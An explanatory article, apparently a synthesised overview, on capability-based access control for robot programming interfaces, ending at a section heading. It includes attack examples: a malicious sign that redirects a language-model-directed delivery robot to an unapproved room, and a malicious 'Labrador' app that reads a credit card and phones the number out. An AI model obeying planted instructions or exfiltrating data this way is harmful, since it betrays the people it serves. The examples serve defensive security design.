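# Capability-based access control for robot programming interfaces

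## What is a capability, and what does a robot's programming interface control?

Capability-based access control for robots lets a program move the robot only in ways that somebody has permitted. A robot's programming interface is the set of calls that programs use to command it, such as "walk to the desk", "grasp the cup" or, at a much lower level, "turn this joint at half a radian per second". If nothing checks those calls, any program that can reach the interface can use all of it. Under capability-based control, each call is a request that software checks against a permission the caller presents, and only a small trusted component sends commands to the motors. The permission is called a *capability*, a term that operating-system researchers coined in the 1960s. A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it in stated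 ways.

The design draws on robot control and on computer security, and the two fields use the word "capability" for different things.

### From a task to a motor current

Robot software usually comes in layers. Each layer turns a coarse instruction into finer ones and tends to run faster than the layer above it. A task planner at the top breaks a job into steps. The planner may be a person, a conventional program or an AI model. A *robot skill* is something the robot can do, such as walking or grasping, and a *high-level call* is a call that names a task or a skill. *Programming of Skill-based Robots* (2024) describes an industrial version in which the user picks robot skills one by one from a list and sets a target object for each. The resulting plan goes to the robot's control system, which fills in the remaining parameters from its own configuration data.

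*Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots Using a PLC* (2026) describes how such a call is carried out. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the kind of industrial computer that runs production lines, has a function block for each skill, with input ports for the parameters and a state machine that monitors execution. The block sends its command and parameters over an industrial network to the robot controller. A matching function there copies the parameters into variables for position, velocity, acceleration, tool and reference frame, then executes the motion command.

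Below that point the work is arithmetic. In *Becoming a Fruit Ninja* (2026), a seven-jointed Franka FR3 arm intercepts objects in flight. A planner revises its target 50 times a second and passes down the joint positions to reach, $q_g$, the joint velocities to have on arrival, $\dot q_g$, and the time left, $T$. A controller running 1,000 times a second, the rate the arm requires, reads the measured positions $q$ and velocities $\dot q$ and computes the acceleration it wants:

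$$a = \frac{2}{T}\left(3\,\frac{q_g - q}{T} - \dot q_g - 2\dot q\right)$$

It then clips $a$ to bounds that slow a joint as it nears the end of its travel. If a joint is at rest 0.3 radians from its goal and should stop there in half a second, the formula gives 7.2 radians per second squared before clipping. A model of the arm's dynamics turns the seven accelerations into seven torques, which the controller clips to the arm's limits. Each torque is a *low-level command*, meaning a joint position, velocity or torque sent to the motor controllers. The command doesn't include what the arm is reaching for or which program requested the motion.

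Rates differ a good deal between machines. The humanoid controller in *SONIC* (2025) reads its input at 100 Hz, plans movement at 10 Hz, runs its control loop at 50 Hz and writes motor commands at 500 Hz. On the two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026), the main computer runs its loop at 1 kHz, while the motor drives (the electronics that regulate the current in each motor) run internally at 4 kHz. The calls below are invented examples for a robot that fetches things.

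| Layer | Example call | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | "Bring the cup from the desk to the kitchen" | Once per task, or again when a step fails |
| Skill | "Grasp the cup, with at most 10 newtons" | Once per skill, with status reports while it runs |
| Motion planner and controller | "Reach these joint positions in 0.5 seconds" | Planning at 10 Hz in *SONIC* and 50 Hz in *Becoming a Fruit Ninja*; control at 50 Hz to 1 kHz |
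| Motor drive | "Apply 4 newton-metres at joint 3" | New commands at 500 Hz to 1 kHz; 4 kHz inside the drives of *AthenaZero* |

A program can send commands below the top level of a robot's control software. *ARTS* (2026), a three-armed platform for surgical research, accepts a target for the tool tip from a surgeon's hand controls, from a program that moves to a goal, or from a *learned policy*, a neural network that maps sensor data to robot actions. The message has the same form in every case, so the researchers can record human and automatic operation as the same kind of training data. The software then processes every target in the same way. It calculates joint speeds that respect the joint limits and the fixed point about which the instrument must pivot, caps each joint's velocity, acceleration and jerk, and sends the result to the arm.

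Those caps apply no matter who sends the target. So do the protections in *A Unified Fractal Impedance Control Framework* (2026), where the joint-level process stops the arm if the layer above stops communicating, and the manufacturer's driver adds torque limits. Limits like these are *safety checks*, which test whether a motion is physically safe. An *authorisation check* tests whether someone entitled to permit the action has done so. A slow, smooth movement of the arm into somebody's handbag passes every safety check described so far, even if nobody has authorised it.

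### Rights stored with the resource, rights held by the program

Access control deals with authorisation. Introductions to it usually start with a table that lists programs down the side and resources across the top. Here is one for the fetching robot.

| | Walking in the corridor | Gripper | Head camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery program | use | use | read |
| Cleaning program | use | none | none |
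| Diagnostics program | none | none | read |

An *access-control list* stores a column of this table with the resource. The gripper's list has one entry, the delivery program, and the software guarding the gripper checks that list whenever a request arrives. A capability system instead stores a row with the program. The delivery program holds one capability for the corridor, one for the gripper and one for reading the camera, and it presents the relevant one with each request.

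*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, compares an access control list to a store clerk checking a customer's name against a list of credit customers, and a capability to a key that fits a lock. The clerk must search the list at every request, which is slow when there are many requests. The lock needs only a quick comparison, but somebody has to prevent forged keys and control how keys are passed on. Keys also make accountability harder, because a lock doesn't record how the person using a key got it. This is a serious drawback on a machine that can injure people. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems combine the two. People set permissions in a list, and a guard reads the list and issues temporary capabilities for the faster mechanisms underneath.

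Lists and capabilities can be described as the columns and rows of one table, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that they differ in how programs refer to resources and in how the table's entries change. The table is a snapshot and leaves out both. The paper calls the belief that lists and capabilities are equivalent the Equivalence Myth.

With an access control list, the delivery program refers to the gripper by a string such as "gripper", which any program can write, and the right to use the gripper is recorded separately. With a capability, the reference itself confers the right, so a program without the right has no way to refer to the gripper. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) illustrates the difference with a word processor. When a user picks a file, today's operating systems give the program the file's path, and the program can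 then use that path or any other with all the user's rights. Under a capability design, the operating system would open the chosen file itself and give the program a handle to that file alone. The user would click the same icon and notice no change.

An access control list must name every program it admits, and somebody has to keep those names current. Miller and colleagues argue that this pushes designers towards coarse categories such as user accounts, because accounts are few and stable while running programs constantly start and stop. They knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. The gap has since narrowed, because phone operating systems commonly treat each app as a separate subject, as Habitat Chronicles notes. But an app is still a much coarser unit than one run of one program, and a person often means to allow a robot only a single run,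 such as one delivery to one room.

A *principal* is a party to whom a system gives rights. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the entity accountable for what a running program does, and principals need not correspond one to one with people. A user might have two principals, one with access to valuable files and one without, and work under the weaker one most of the day to avoid accidents. A committee might share a principal that no member can use alone. On a robot, the principal is the person, program or model on whose authority a request is made.

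Working under the weaker identity applies *least privilege*, the principle that every program should have only the authority its current task needs. This mostly limits damage. A fault in the cleaning program above cannot crush anything in the gripper, because that program has no right to the gripper. If something is crushed, an investigator has to examine only one program instead of three.

*Ambient authority* works against this. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and they compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions are an example. A program asks to open a file without presenting a capability, and the operating system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The robot equivalent is a program that can drive the arm just because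 it runs on the arm's computer.

These ideas work only if no request can bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder call this rule *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. This rule is awkward to apply to a robot, because a 1 kHz controller that checks a permission once and then moves for ten seconds sends 10,000 commands based on that one check. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default and granting it only by explicit permission. A mistake in such a system tends to block a legitimate request, which prompts the user to complain, whereas a mistake in a system built on prohibitions allows a request that should have been refused and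 may go unnoticed.

The *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work correctly for the permissions to hold. In the shared computers of 1975, it included the supervisor, the program that labelled every other program with its rights. A single wrong label made the protection fail. Saltzer and Schroeder want these components to be small because someone has to read their code line by line to find flaws that open unwanted access paths. Ordinary use does not reveal such flaws, since ordinary users do not try improper paths.

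A robot's trusted computing base includes everything that can write to the motor drives. In *A Unified Fractal Impedance Control Framework*, the task layer sends commands to the joint-level process as network messages. If nothing restricts who may send those messages, the trusted computing base of any robot built this way includes every program that can reach the joint-level process, however carefully the higher-level skills are checked.

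### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a billing file, told in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy called the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in its own directory. To allow this, the operators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

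The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, for an unrelated purpose. A program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it is a *confused deputy*. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write them in its own directory, but the directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code, and some callers might have legitimate access to it. It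 could refuse BILL by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever another appeared. Tymshare's rules for when a program might open a file kept growing until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The engineers then added a system call that let a program select which of its two authorities to use for a given request, but some applications soon needed more than two.

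With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it one for the output file. Each capability identifies a file and permits writing to it. The customer has no capability for BILL and so can't give one to the compiler, which therefore needs no list of forbidden names.

Robots can fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital robot has permission to open the medicine cabinet because it restocks the cabinet at night, and its "fetch" skill accepts a location from anyone in the corridor. A visitor asks it to fetch the box from the cabinet. The robot has permission to open the cabinet and the motion is safe, so the visitor gets the box. If every fetch request had to carry the requester's own capability for the location, the visitor's request would fail.

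Hardy had a professional stake in capability systems as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, and he gives no measurements to support his report that such systems turned out "usually smaller" than list-based equivalents. The logic of the compiler story does not depend on that report. However, Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding separate capabilities for separate purposes can still be confused if it tries each one until one works. Capabilities let a programmer keep the purposes apart, but the programmer still has to write the program that way.

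### Two meanings of "capability"

In everyday engineering usage, a system's capabilities are what it can do. Habitat Chronicles opens by warning that this meaning is confusingly close to the technical one. Robotics papers and specifications mostly use the everyday meaning. For instance, *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) refers to "capability modules" for navigation, grasping and handing objects to people.

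| | "Capability" in robotics | "Capability" in computer security |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | What the robot can do | What its holder may make the robot do |
| Example | "This robot can grip with up to 50 newtons" | "The holder may close this gripper, with up to 10 newtons, until noon" |
| Who has it | The robot | The program making the request |
| What changes it | New hardware or software, or a fault | Someone grants it, narrows it or withdraws it |

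From here on, "robot skill" covers the robotics meaning, and "capability" always means the permission.

Qin and colleagues distinguish what a robot is able to do from what it is permitted to do. In one of their scenarios, a robot has a working module for handing over an instrument, but the module needs authority to operate within half a metre of a person, and the policy in force permits only travel along corridors. They propose that each module declare the permissions it requires, along with its inputs, hardware needs and so on, so that a checker can find such gaps before the robot runs. Their checker predicted 10 of 32 documented integration failures in one collection of robot software bugs and 10 of 16 in another, but it did so using other parts of the declaration. They describe the permission part as forward-looking, with no documented bugs to support it yet.

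Unix uses the word "capability" in another sense. Its "POSIX capabilities" are a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a program change the ownership of any file on the machine. These flags are permissions, but Miller and colleagues point out that a fixed set of them cannot single out one file among thousands. A robot permission that reads "may use the arm" has the same defect, because it covers every object within reach.

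A published list of robot skills is an even weaker control. RCAN is an open protocol for communicating with robots. Its specification's *§9 Capabilities* has each robot declare its "capabilities" so that client programs can discover what it does, and requires the robot to reject commands for anything undeclared. For example, a robot with no arm must refuse arm commands. This rule blocks commands the robot cannot carry out, but it treats all callers alike. RCAN's draft *§18 Capability Advertisement Protocol* adds that parameters such as top speed and gripping force are advisory and describe the robot, not the client's request.

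OpenCastor's *RCAN Protocol* restricts callers through a separate mechanism called scopes. These are access levels that rise from discovering that the robot exists, through reading its status, to sending it commands. The table in RCAN's section on capabilities lists the scope each skill requires. Navigation to a waypoint and direct, real-time motor commands both require the CONTROL scope.

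## Why should "walk" or "grasp" be a request rather than a motor command?

RCAN puts waypoints and motor commands in the same scope, but they contain very different information for software to check. A waypoint specifies a place, which software can compare with the places where the caller may send the robot, while a motor command specifies only a joint and a number. This difference is the main reason to make programs request "walk" or "grasp" instead of sending motor commands.

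### What a command contains

Suppose a householder lets a program fetch cups, on condition that the robot stays out of the bedroom and leaves the medicine alone. A command to apply 4 newton-metres at joint 3 looks the same whether the arm is reaching for a cup or a bottle of pills. To enforce the householder's rule, a checker would have to infer from thousands of such commands, together with camera images and a map, where the robot is going and what it is about to pick up. The call "grasp the cup" specifies the object, so a checker can look it up in the caller's *grant*, the content of a capability, which sets out the skills, places, objects, limits and times the capability covers.

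Some rules about places do work close to the motors, though. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, describe a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers run their own programs on miniature wheeled robots. An overhead camera tracks every robot, and software adjusts velocity commands to keep the robots apart and inside a rectangular arena. For a robot at position $x$ between a left wall at $B_l$ and a right wall at $B_r$, the software computes

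$$h = (B_r - x)(x - B_l)$$

which is positive inside the arena and zero at either wall. It then accepts a velocity $u$ only if

$$(2x - B_r - B_l)\,u \le \gamma h$$

where the constant $\gamma$ sets how briskly a robot may approach a wall. Take an arena 3 metres wide and $\gamma$ equal to 1 per second. A robot 10 centimetres from the right-hand wall has $h = 0.29$ and may move towards the wall at no more than about 0.10 metres per second. At the wall itself $h$ is zero, so the only velocities left are zero and those that lead away. When a program asks for more, the software substitutes the closest velocity that satisfies all the limits, and it repeats the calculation about 20 times a second.

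A similar barrier could keep a household robot out of the bedroom if the robot has a map and a reliable estimate of its own position. It couldn't protect the medicine, because the formula has no term for what the gripper is holding or who made the request. Low-level commands can therefore be checked against some rules about places, but rules about particular objects, people and purposes need information that the commands lack.

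A request that carries this information also leaves a usable record. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for unlocking the front door of a smart home. The requesting program needs a current permission that names both it and the door, and a phone, camera or button must have shown within the last 30 seconds that a resident is at home. The software refuses all unlock requests when the house is in holiday or lockdown mode. Each refusal produces a record of the conditions that failed, for example that the evidence of a resident was 187 seconds old. The tests ended at a software inbox, with no real lock connected, but the record would be the same with one. By comparison, a one-minute log of torque commands for a seven-jointed arm at 1 kHz contains 420,000 numbers but no record of why they were sent.

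Software can also put a request to a person. Most people can answer "May the robot take the box from the medicine cabinet?", but nobody can judge a torque command, least of all in the one millisecond that a 1 kHz controller has for each command. Zhan and colleagues timed several ways of deciding whether to unlock a door. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that control robot arms, gives a figure for a general-purpose model that checks proposed actions against camera images.

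| Method of deciding | Time per decision | Motor commands due in that time at 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison inside one program (Zhan and colleagues) | 14 microseconds | Less than 1 |
| The same comparison through a message broker, with a fresh reading of the home's state (Zhan and colleagues) | About 1 millisecond | About 1 |
| Language model that reads the rule as prose (Zhan and colleagues) | 0.4 to 5.4 seconds | 400 to 5,400 |
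| General-purpose model that reviews camera images (Zhu and colleagues) | About 20 seconds | About 20,000 |

A simple comparison is therefore fast enough to check each motor command. A decision that involves another computer, a model or a human being is too slow, and rules about people and objects often require such decisions. A 20-second decision may be tolerable once per task, but Zhu and colleagues found that too slow for a system that made ten or more checks in each task, and switched to faster models.

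Deciding once per task is risky because the world can change after the decision. In one of Zhu and colleagues' test tasks, a robot lifts a dumbbell to put it in a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket during the lift. Their system pauses long movements to check again before the gripper opens or the robot pours, since those steps are hard to undo. Even so, a task's ten or more checks are far fewer than a thousand a second.

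### The Labrador app

Finnicum and King made an early version of the argument in *Building Secure Robot Applications* (2011). They expected people to install robot apps from a store, as they do on phones. An app would call "Move to location X", and each robot would carry out the call with its own wheels, legs or treads, so developers would not have to rewrite the app for every machine. They wanted the security rules at the same level, expressed in terms of people, places and actions instead of files, processes and network sockets.

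Their main example is an app that makes a robot act like a Labrador and fetch a ball. It asks for four permissions, each with an obvious innocent use. The owner doesn't allow it to connect to the internet, so they assume nothing it sees can leave the house. But the app is malicious. It watches the owner for days until it sees a credit card and stores the number. Then, when the house is empty, the robot picks up the telephone, dials, and reads the number aloud.

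| Permission | Use in the game | Use in the theft | What the narrower policy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Recognise the ball | Read the credit card | Locate the tennis ball; recognise and locate the user under a pseudonym |
| Movement | Run after the ball | Reach the telephone | Move to the ball or to the user |
| Arm | Pick up the ball | Lift the receiver and dial | Not stated |
| Speakers | Bark | Read out the number | Speak only when the user is present |

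The right-hand column shows the policy that Finnicum and King propose instead, which would block the theft at several steps. The app receives only the locations of a ball and an unnamed person, not camera images, so it never obtains the card number. It has no right to go to the telephone, or to speak when the house is empty. The policy doesn't cover the arm, which any fetching app needs. A right to grasp only the tennis ball would fill that gap, but a general right to "use the arm" would let the app pick up the telephone again.

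None of the four original permissions looks alarming, and a reviewer who considered them one at a time would probably approve them all, but the combination causes harm. It also gets around the refusal of internet access, because the robot can send the number to the telephone as sound, and the telephone network can then transmit it. An operating system on a desktop computer can at least list the channels through which data leaves, but a robot with an arm and a voice can use any device in the house as a channel.

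Finnicum and King programmed a robot, a small mobile base with a laptop and a depth camera, to fetch coffee. Their software gave the coffee app an opaque handle for the customer, a token that stands for a person without revealing who it is. The app could check whether somebody was the same person as before, or request that person's likely location. It could pass the returned location to "move to location" without learning where the place was. The handle works much like a capability, although Finnicum and King don't discuss whether an app could forge a handle.

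A robot can also physically defeat its own restrictions. In computer security, people generally accept that anyone with physical access to a machine can get at its data, and a robot potentially has physical access to itself. It might turn a camera that was pointed at the wall, plug in a sensor that its owner deliberately disconnected, or sabotage its own safety devices. It can drive from a workshop into a children's playroom, or move its microphone within earshot of a conversation. A grant for the arm therefore has to exclude parts of the robot and its equipment, just as it excludes the telephone, and torque limits alone cannot express this.

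Finnicum and King make this argument by example in *Building Secure Robot Applications*, a position paper in which they neither run the Labrador app nor enforce the narrower policy. They call it a challenge to find terms that matter for security and that a robot can enforce. For example, enforcing "when the user is present" depends on the robot recognising the user. They note that robots are never certain where they are or whom they are dealing with, and that the methods involved had hardly been tested against someone impersonating a legitimate user.

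Finnicum later did some of the missing work. His *Abstractions and security concepts for a robot operating system* (2013) describes a system for such apps and reports that a bartending app delivered drinks in ten out of ten trials. He also tested user recognition against attackers and found it robust. The bartending trials show that useful apps can run on high-level calls, but not that the system would stop a malicious app. The title of a presentation by King (2018), *A(nother) case for research on secure robot apps*, suggests that he still thought the subject needed advocates.

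### A safe trip to the wrong room

Robots already have many safety checks on their motion, but improving these would not replace authorization checks, because a movement can be safe without being authorized. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a study of robots directed by language models, gives an example. An operator sends a delivery robot with a package from Desk A to Room 101. On the way, the robot encounters a malicious sign saying that the destination is now Room 103. The robot can reach Room 103 without hitting anything or exceeding a speed limit, so a safety check would allow the trip even though the operator approved Room 101, not Room 103.

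They define the two properties separately. A safety policy $S(s,a)$ equals 1 if action $a$ is safe when the robot and its surroundings are in state $s$. An authorisation policy $\Pi_M(s,t)$ is the set of actions that mission $M$ permits in state $s$ at time $t$. The robot may act only if

$$S(s,a) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a \in \Pi_M(s,t)$$

Either condition can fail without the other.

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
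|---|---|---|
| Safe | The robot takes the package to Room 101 along a clear corridor. It may proceed. | The robot takes the package to Room 103 along a clear corridor. Only the authorisation check stops it. |
| Unsafe | The robot heads for Room 101, but a patient has fallen in its path. Only the safety check stops it. | The robot heads for Room 103, and the patient is lying in that path. Either check stops it. |

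If the operator now approves Room 103, the trip there becomes authorised without any change to the motion. The trip to Room 101 becomes safe when somebody helps the patient up, which requires no new permission. Improving either the authorisation check or the safety check therefore doesn't fix the gap in the other.

An authorised action can be unsafe even when it causes no collision. Zhu and colleagues had a user tell a robot to put the item on the left into the water on the right. The item was a phone, and Claude Opus 5.5, controlling a real arm, dropped it into the bowl. The arm hit nothing on the way, and the action was authorised if the phone belonged to the user. Checks on collisions, force and speed miss this kind of hazard because it depends on what the object is.

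This example also shows that a high-level request may not identify the object involved. A reader can't tell from "the item on the left" that the item is a phone, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reviewer needs the camera images as well as the command. Permission checks have the same problem. A rule about medicine can't be applied if the request refers only to "the box" and no component establishes which box that is.

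### Low-level research, broad calls and untrusted skills

People who design controllers can't do their work through a "grasp" call, because they study what happens inside it. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes an interface for them. A researcher's computer can send to the arm, 1,000 times a second, joint torques, joint positions or velocities, or tool poses or velocities. While the interface is active, the researcher has exclusive control of the arm and hand, and the manufacturer's apps cannot run.

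Not all research needs this. *A Modular Robotic Arm Control Stack for Research* describes a Franka arm that researchers control by calling skills from Python, while a C++ program runs the 1 kHz loop. Each skill combines a trajectory generator, a feedback controller and a stopping rule, and researchers can feed in sensor data, such as an object's estimated position, as the arm moves. The designers built it to try out new control methods quickly.

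For work that needs motor commands, low-level access can be a separate permission, which its owner grants to particular people in a particular place. The Robotarium works roughly like this. A mechanical engineer can set wheel velocities, a school pupil can send waypoints, and a swarm researcher can command whole formations. The same collision barrier applies by default at every level and changes a command only when a collision is imminent. Users can switch it off if their program scores well enough in a simulated collision test. Staff screen applicants by hand and don't let anyone steer the robots live over the internet.

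Such a coarse permission is acceptable there because the robots are tiny and the arena contains nothing private or fragile except other robots. It would be harder to justify for torque control of an arm on a hospital ward, even if the manufacturer licensed it only to trained staff. The objection is stronger against learned policies that output joint commands and never make a high-level call, because people want to use them outside laboratories.

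A second complaint, that a high-level call can be far too broad, is correct. "Tidy the house" permits much more than "turn joint 3 by five degrees", so moving the check up a level doesn't by itself achieve least privilege. Chepuri and Srivastava observe that a robot with permission to "pick" can take the blue container instead of the approved red one, and that a robot with permission to "move" can enter another floor. The same camera action can photograph a public corridor or a private office. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it proves who approved a mission and that nobody has altered it since, but the mission may still be too broad.

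A permission should specify the object, the place and the numerical limits along with the skill, as in "grasp the red container, in the pharmacy, with at most 10 newtons". Someone has to write those details, and whoever approves the permission has to understand them. Finnicum and King doubted that the approval screens of phone apps would work for robots, where there are more options and mistakes have worse consequences. Narrow permissions also block harmless actions more often. If someone moves a cup from the desk to a shelf, a program permitted to take it only from the desk has to request permission again, and an owner who tires of such requests may grant access to the whole kitchen.

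The hardest objection to answer is that approving a request doesn't guarantee that the code will carry it out correctly. Suppose a *permission gateway*, the component that decides whether the caller's grant covers a request, approves "walk to Room 101". If the walking software is faulty or malicious, the robot may go to Room 103 anyway. Xu, Zhang and Bao (2021) explain why this is a practical worry in *Analysis and Mitigation of Function Interaction Risks in Robot Apps*. Developers commonly assemble robot apps from packages that third parties publish through ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework. Unlike phone app stores, the ROS platform ran no security check on submitted code. A public database of robot flaws listed 17 vulnerabilities and 834 bugs across ROS repositories, and most were still unfixed. Because the parts of an app constantly exchange data, one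 malicious part can influence the rest, for instance by raising the robot's speed until it fails to detect obstacles.

Published designs mostly assume that this problem does not arise. Zhan and colleagues' checker is small, about 160 lines of Python including the code that checks changes to the rules, but its guarantee also relies on the message broker, the database that holds the home's state and everything that writes to that database. Chepuri and Srivastava list nine trusted components, including the clock and the software that estimates the robot's position. They also assume that no attacker can alter the motor controller or insert commands after the check. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) limits its guarantee to systems in which every action passes through one trusted gate and the policy and state data are correct. It does not cover detecting malicious skills.

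Designers can still reduce how much they have to trust a skill. Finnicum and King propose a small kernel that passes messages between separate modules, so that they communicate only through an interface that is easy to inspect. A designer could then let the walking module drive the legs but not the gripper. *A secure and conflict free control platform for Care-O-Bot 4*, a master's thesis about a service robot, describes a platform that uses a firewall to isolate each motion controller from the hardware interface, so that an unauthorised controller cannot move the robot. The component behind the firewall can then act as an *actuator gateway*, the only one permitted to send commands to the motors.

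If the actuator gateway also enforced a boundary like the Robotarium's around the corridor and Room 101, a corrupt walking skill could move too slowly or stop in the wrong spot, but it couldn't enter Room 103. Grasping is harder to restrict because the red and blue containers may be side by side within the same boundary, and the torques don't show which one the robot has picked up.

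## What must a permission to move specify, and who can grant it?

A permission gateway compares each request with a grant, so it can enforce only the limits in the grant. A grant for "grasp" with no further terms covers the red container, the blue container and the telephone in Finnicum and King's Labrador example.

In an invented example, a 40 kg office robot with one arm has permission to fetch one cup from the kitchen and take it through the corridor to desk 4 within ten minutes. It may move at up to 0.8 metres per second and grip with up to 20 newtons of force, and it must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. Few people would give an instruction this precise, but it still omits which sensors the program may read, which parts of the robot may touch things, and whether the robot may do anything irreversible. The table adds those terms.

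| What the grant limits | Term for the cup errand | What the robot could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Walk, grasp, carry, put down | Open doors and drawers |
| Body parts | Only the gripper may touch anything, and only in the kitchen and at desk 4 | Shove a chair aside with its elbow |
| Region | Kitchen, corridor, one metre around desk 4 | Take a short cut through a meeting |
| Object | One cup, the white one by the kettle | Pick up the phone lying next to it |
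| Speed | At most 0.8 m/s | Travel as fast as its motors allow |
| Force | At most 20 N of grip | Crack the cup or crush a finger |
| Distance from people | At least 0.5 m | Brush past somebody in the corridor |
| Sensors | Positions of the cup and of people; no stored images, no microphone | Record conversations on the way |
| Time | Ten minutes from approval | Run the errand at midnight |
| Number of uses | One delivery | Empty the cupboard, cup by cup |
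| Irreversible acts | None | Pour the contents down the sink |

Each row sets a limit that the others don't. At 0.8 m/s, the robot can travel 480 metres in ten minutes, so without the region limit it could move throughout the building before the permission expired.

### Choosing the numbers

A moving robot's kinetic energy depends on its mass $m$ and the square of its speed $v$:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

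At 0.8 m/s the 40 kg robot carries 12.8 joules, about as much as a 1 kg bag of sugar that has fallen 1.3 metres. Doubling the speed limit to 1.6 m/s quadruples the energy of a collision to 51.2 joules. With 20 kg of paper on its back, the robot carries 19.2 joules at 0.8 m/s and would have to slow to about 0.65 m/s to get back to 12.8. A grant that limits only speed therefore relies on an unstated assumption about weight. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, because the same 12.8 joules does more harm through a sharp edge, or to a person with a wall behind them.

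A force limit can be too low as well as too high. Suppose the full cup weighs 0.4 kg, so gravity pulls on it with 3.9 newtons, and the coefficient of friction between cup and fingers is 0.3. Two fingers that each press with force $F$ can hold up $2 \times 0.3 \times F$. With a limit of 20 newtons per finger, they can hold up 12 newtons, which is ample, but with a limit of 5 they can hold up only 3, and the cup slides out. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to know roughly how heavy and how slippery the cup is.

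Distance is harder to specify because people move. If somebody walks up to the robot, the gap falls below 0.5 metres even when the robot stands still. The grant therefore has to require that the robot not approach within 0.5 metres of anyone, and that it stop or back away when someone else closes the gap. A robot half a metre wide needs a corridor at least 1.5 metres wide to pass a person of the same width with half a metre between them. In a narrower corridor it has to wait, and the ten minutes may run out. It also can't hand the cup to the person at desk 4, so it has to set the cup down on the desk without touching them.

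### Arm commands that move the whole robot

A skill's name does not reliably indicate its effects. Spot, a four-legged robot, can carry an arm on its body. Boston Dynamics' *Arm Concepts* describes a command message with separate fields for the arm, the gripper and "mobility", which covers walking and standing. Even if a designer attached a separate permission to each field, an arm command could still make the robot walk, because one of the mobility requests, FollowArmCommand, makes the base move in response to the position of the hand. After that request, when a program asks the hand to move forward, the robot walks forward. In the manufacturer's chalk-drawing example, the program specifies the path of the hand, and the whole robot moves to follow it.

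Spot also continues earlier requests. If a message fills in only one of the three fields, the previous requests in the other two stay active. Suppose a planner switches on the follow mode and then hands control to a helper program that has permission to use only the arm. While the mode is on, the helper can walk the robot down the corridor by sending only arm commands. A gateway that checked each message in isolation would approve them all. To catch this, the gateway must track which requests are already running.

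Spot's higher-level services combine even more actions. According to Boston Dynamics' *Arm Services*, the service for picking things up first walks the robot to the object. The door service is given a location, where Spot searches for the handle, grabs it, opens the door and walks through. If there is no latch, Spot pushes the door with its wrist. If an owner permits "open the door" so that Spot can let out a colleague whose hands are full, the owner has also permitted the robot to enter the next room.

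A grant should limit effects, such as where the robot's base may stand and what its gripper may touch. The gateway should check that the caller's grants permit every effect a skill can have. For example, a call to pick up a cup in the kitchen needs permission to grasp that cup and permission to walk to a spot where the arm can reach it.

The arm itself won't enforce the remaining terms. Boston Dynamics warns that the arm can avoid the robot's own body but not people or obstacles, so the operator must watch it and stop it when necessary. Spot automatically limits the arm's torques to make a fall less likely when the arm hits something, but Boston Dynamics tells users not to rely on this as a safety feature. Some other component would have to enforce the limits of 0.5 metres and 20 newtons.

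### ECM Contracts

Qin and colleagues, whose ECM Contracts have each robot module declare what it needs, give a published list of what such permissions cover.

| Kind of permission | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Physical | Zones the robot may enter, distance from people, force |
| Data | Sensor streams, maps, object databases, user data |
| Network | Cloud services, AI models hosted elsewhere, other outside interfaces |
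| Operational | Irreversible actions, high-force operations, safety-critical manoeuvres |
| Audit | Compulsory logging, traceability, review |

The permission for the cup errand should include the network row, because a program that needs the kitchen camera to find the cup may not need to send the pictures to a model on somebody else's computer. The list has no expiry time or number of uses. That makes sense for a declaration, which describes a module that stays installed, but a grant should specify both because it covers only one errand.

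ECM Contracts acknowledges that no documented bugs yet support its treatment of permissions, so it bases that treatment on existing access-control tools and industrial safety standards. But the absence of such bugs is only weak evidence that robots don't need permissions, because a robot that enforces no permissions can't fail when one is missing.

One of their scenarios shows why a grant must cover failed attempts. When a grasp fails, a grasping module tries again with more force. If the 20-newton limit applied only to the first attempt, the second would exceed it. A later version of the module tries a different grasp instead, and it is unclear whether three tries at one cup count as one use or three. For the cup errand, the grant could count completed deliveries, set a separate maximum for attempts, and apply the force limit to every attempt. Qin and colleagues' sample contract allows three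 retries and hands control to a person after three failures.

### Uncertain positions and mistaken cups

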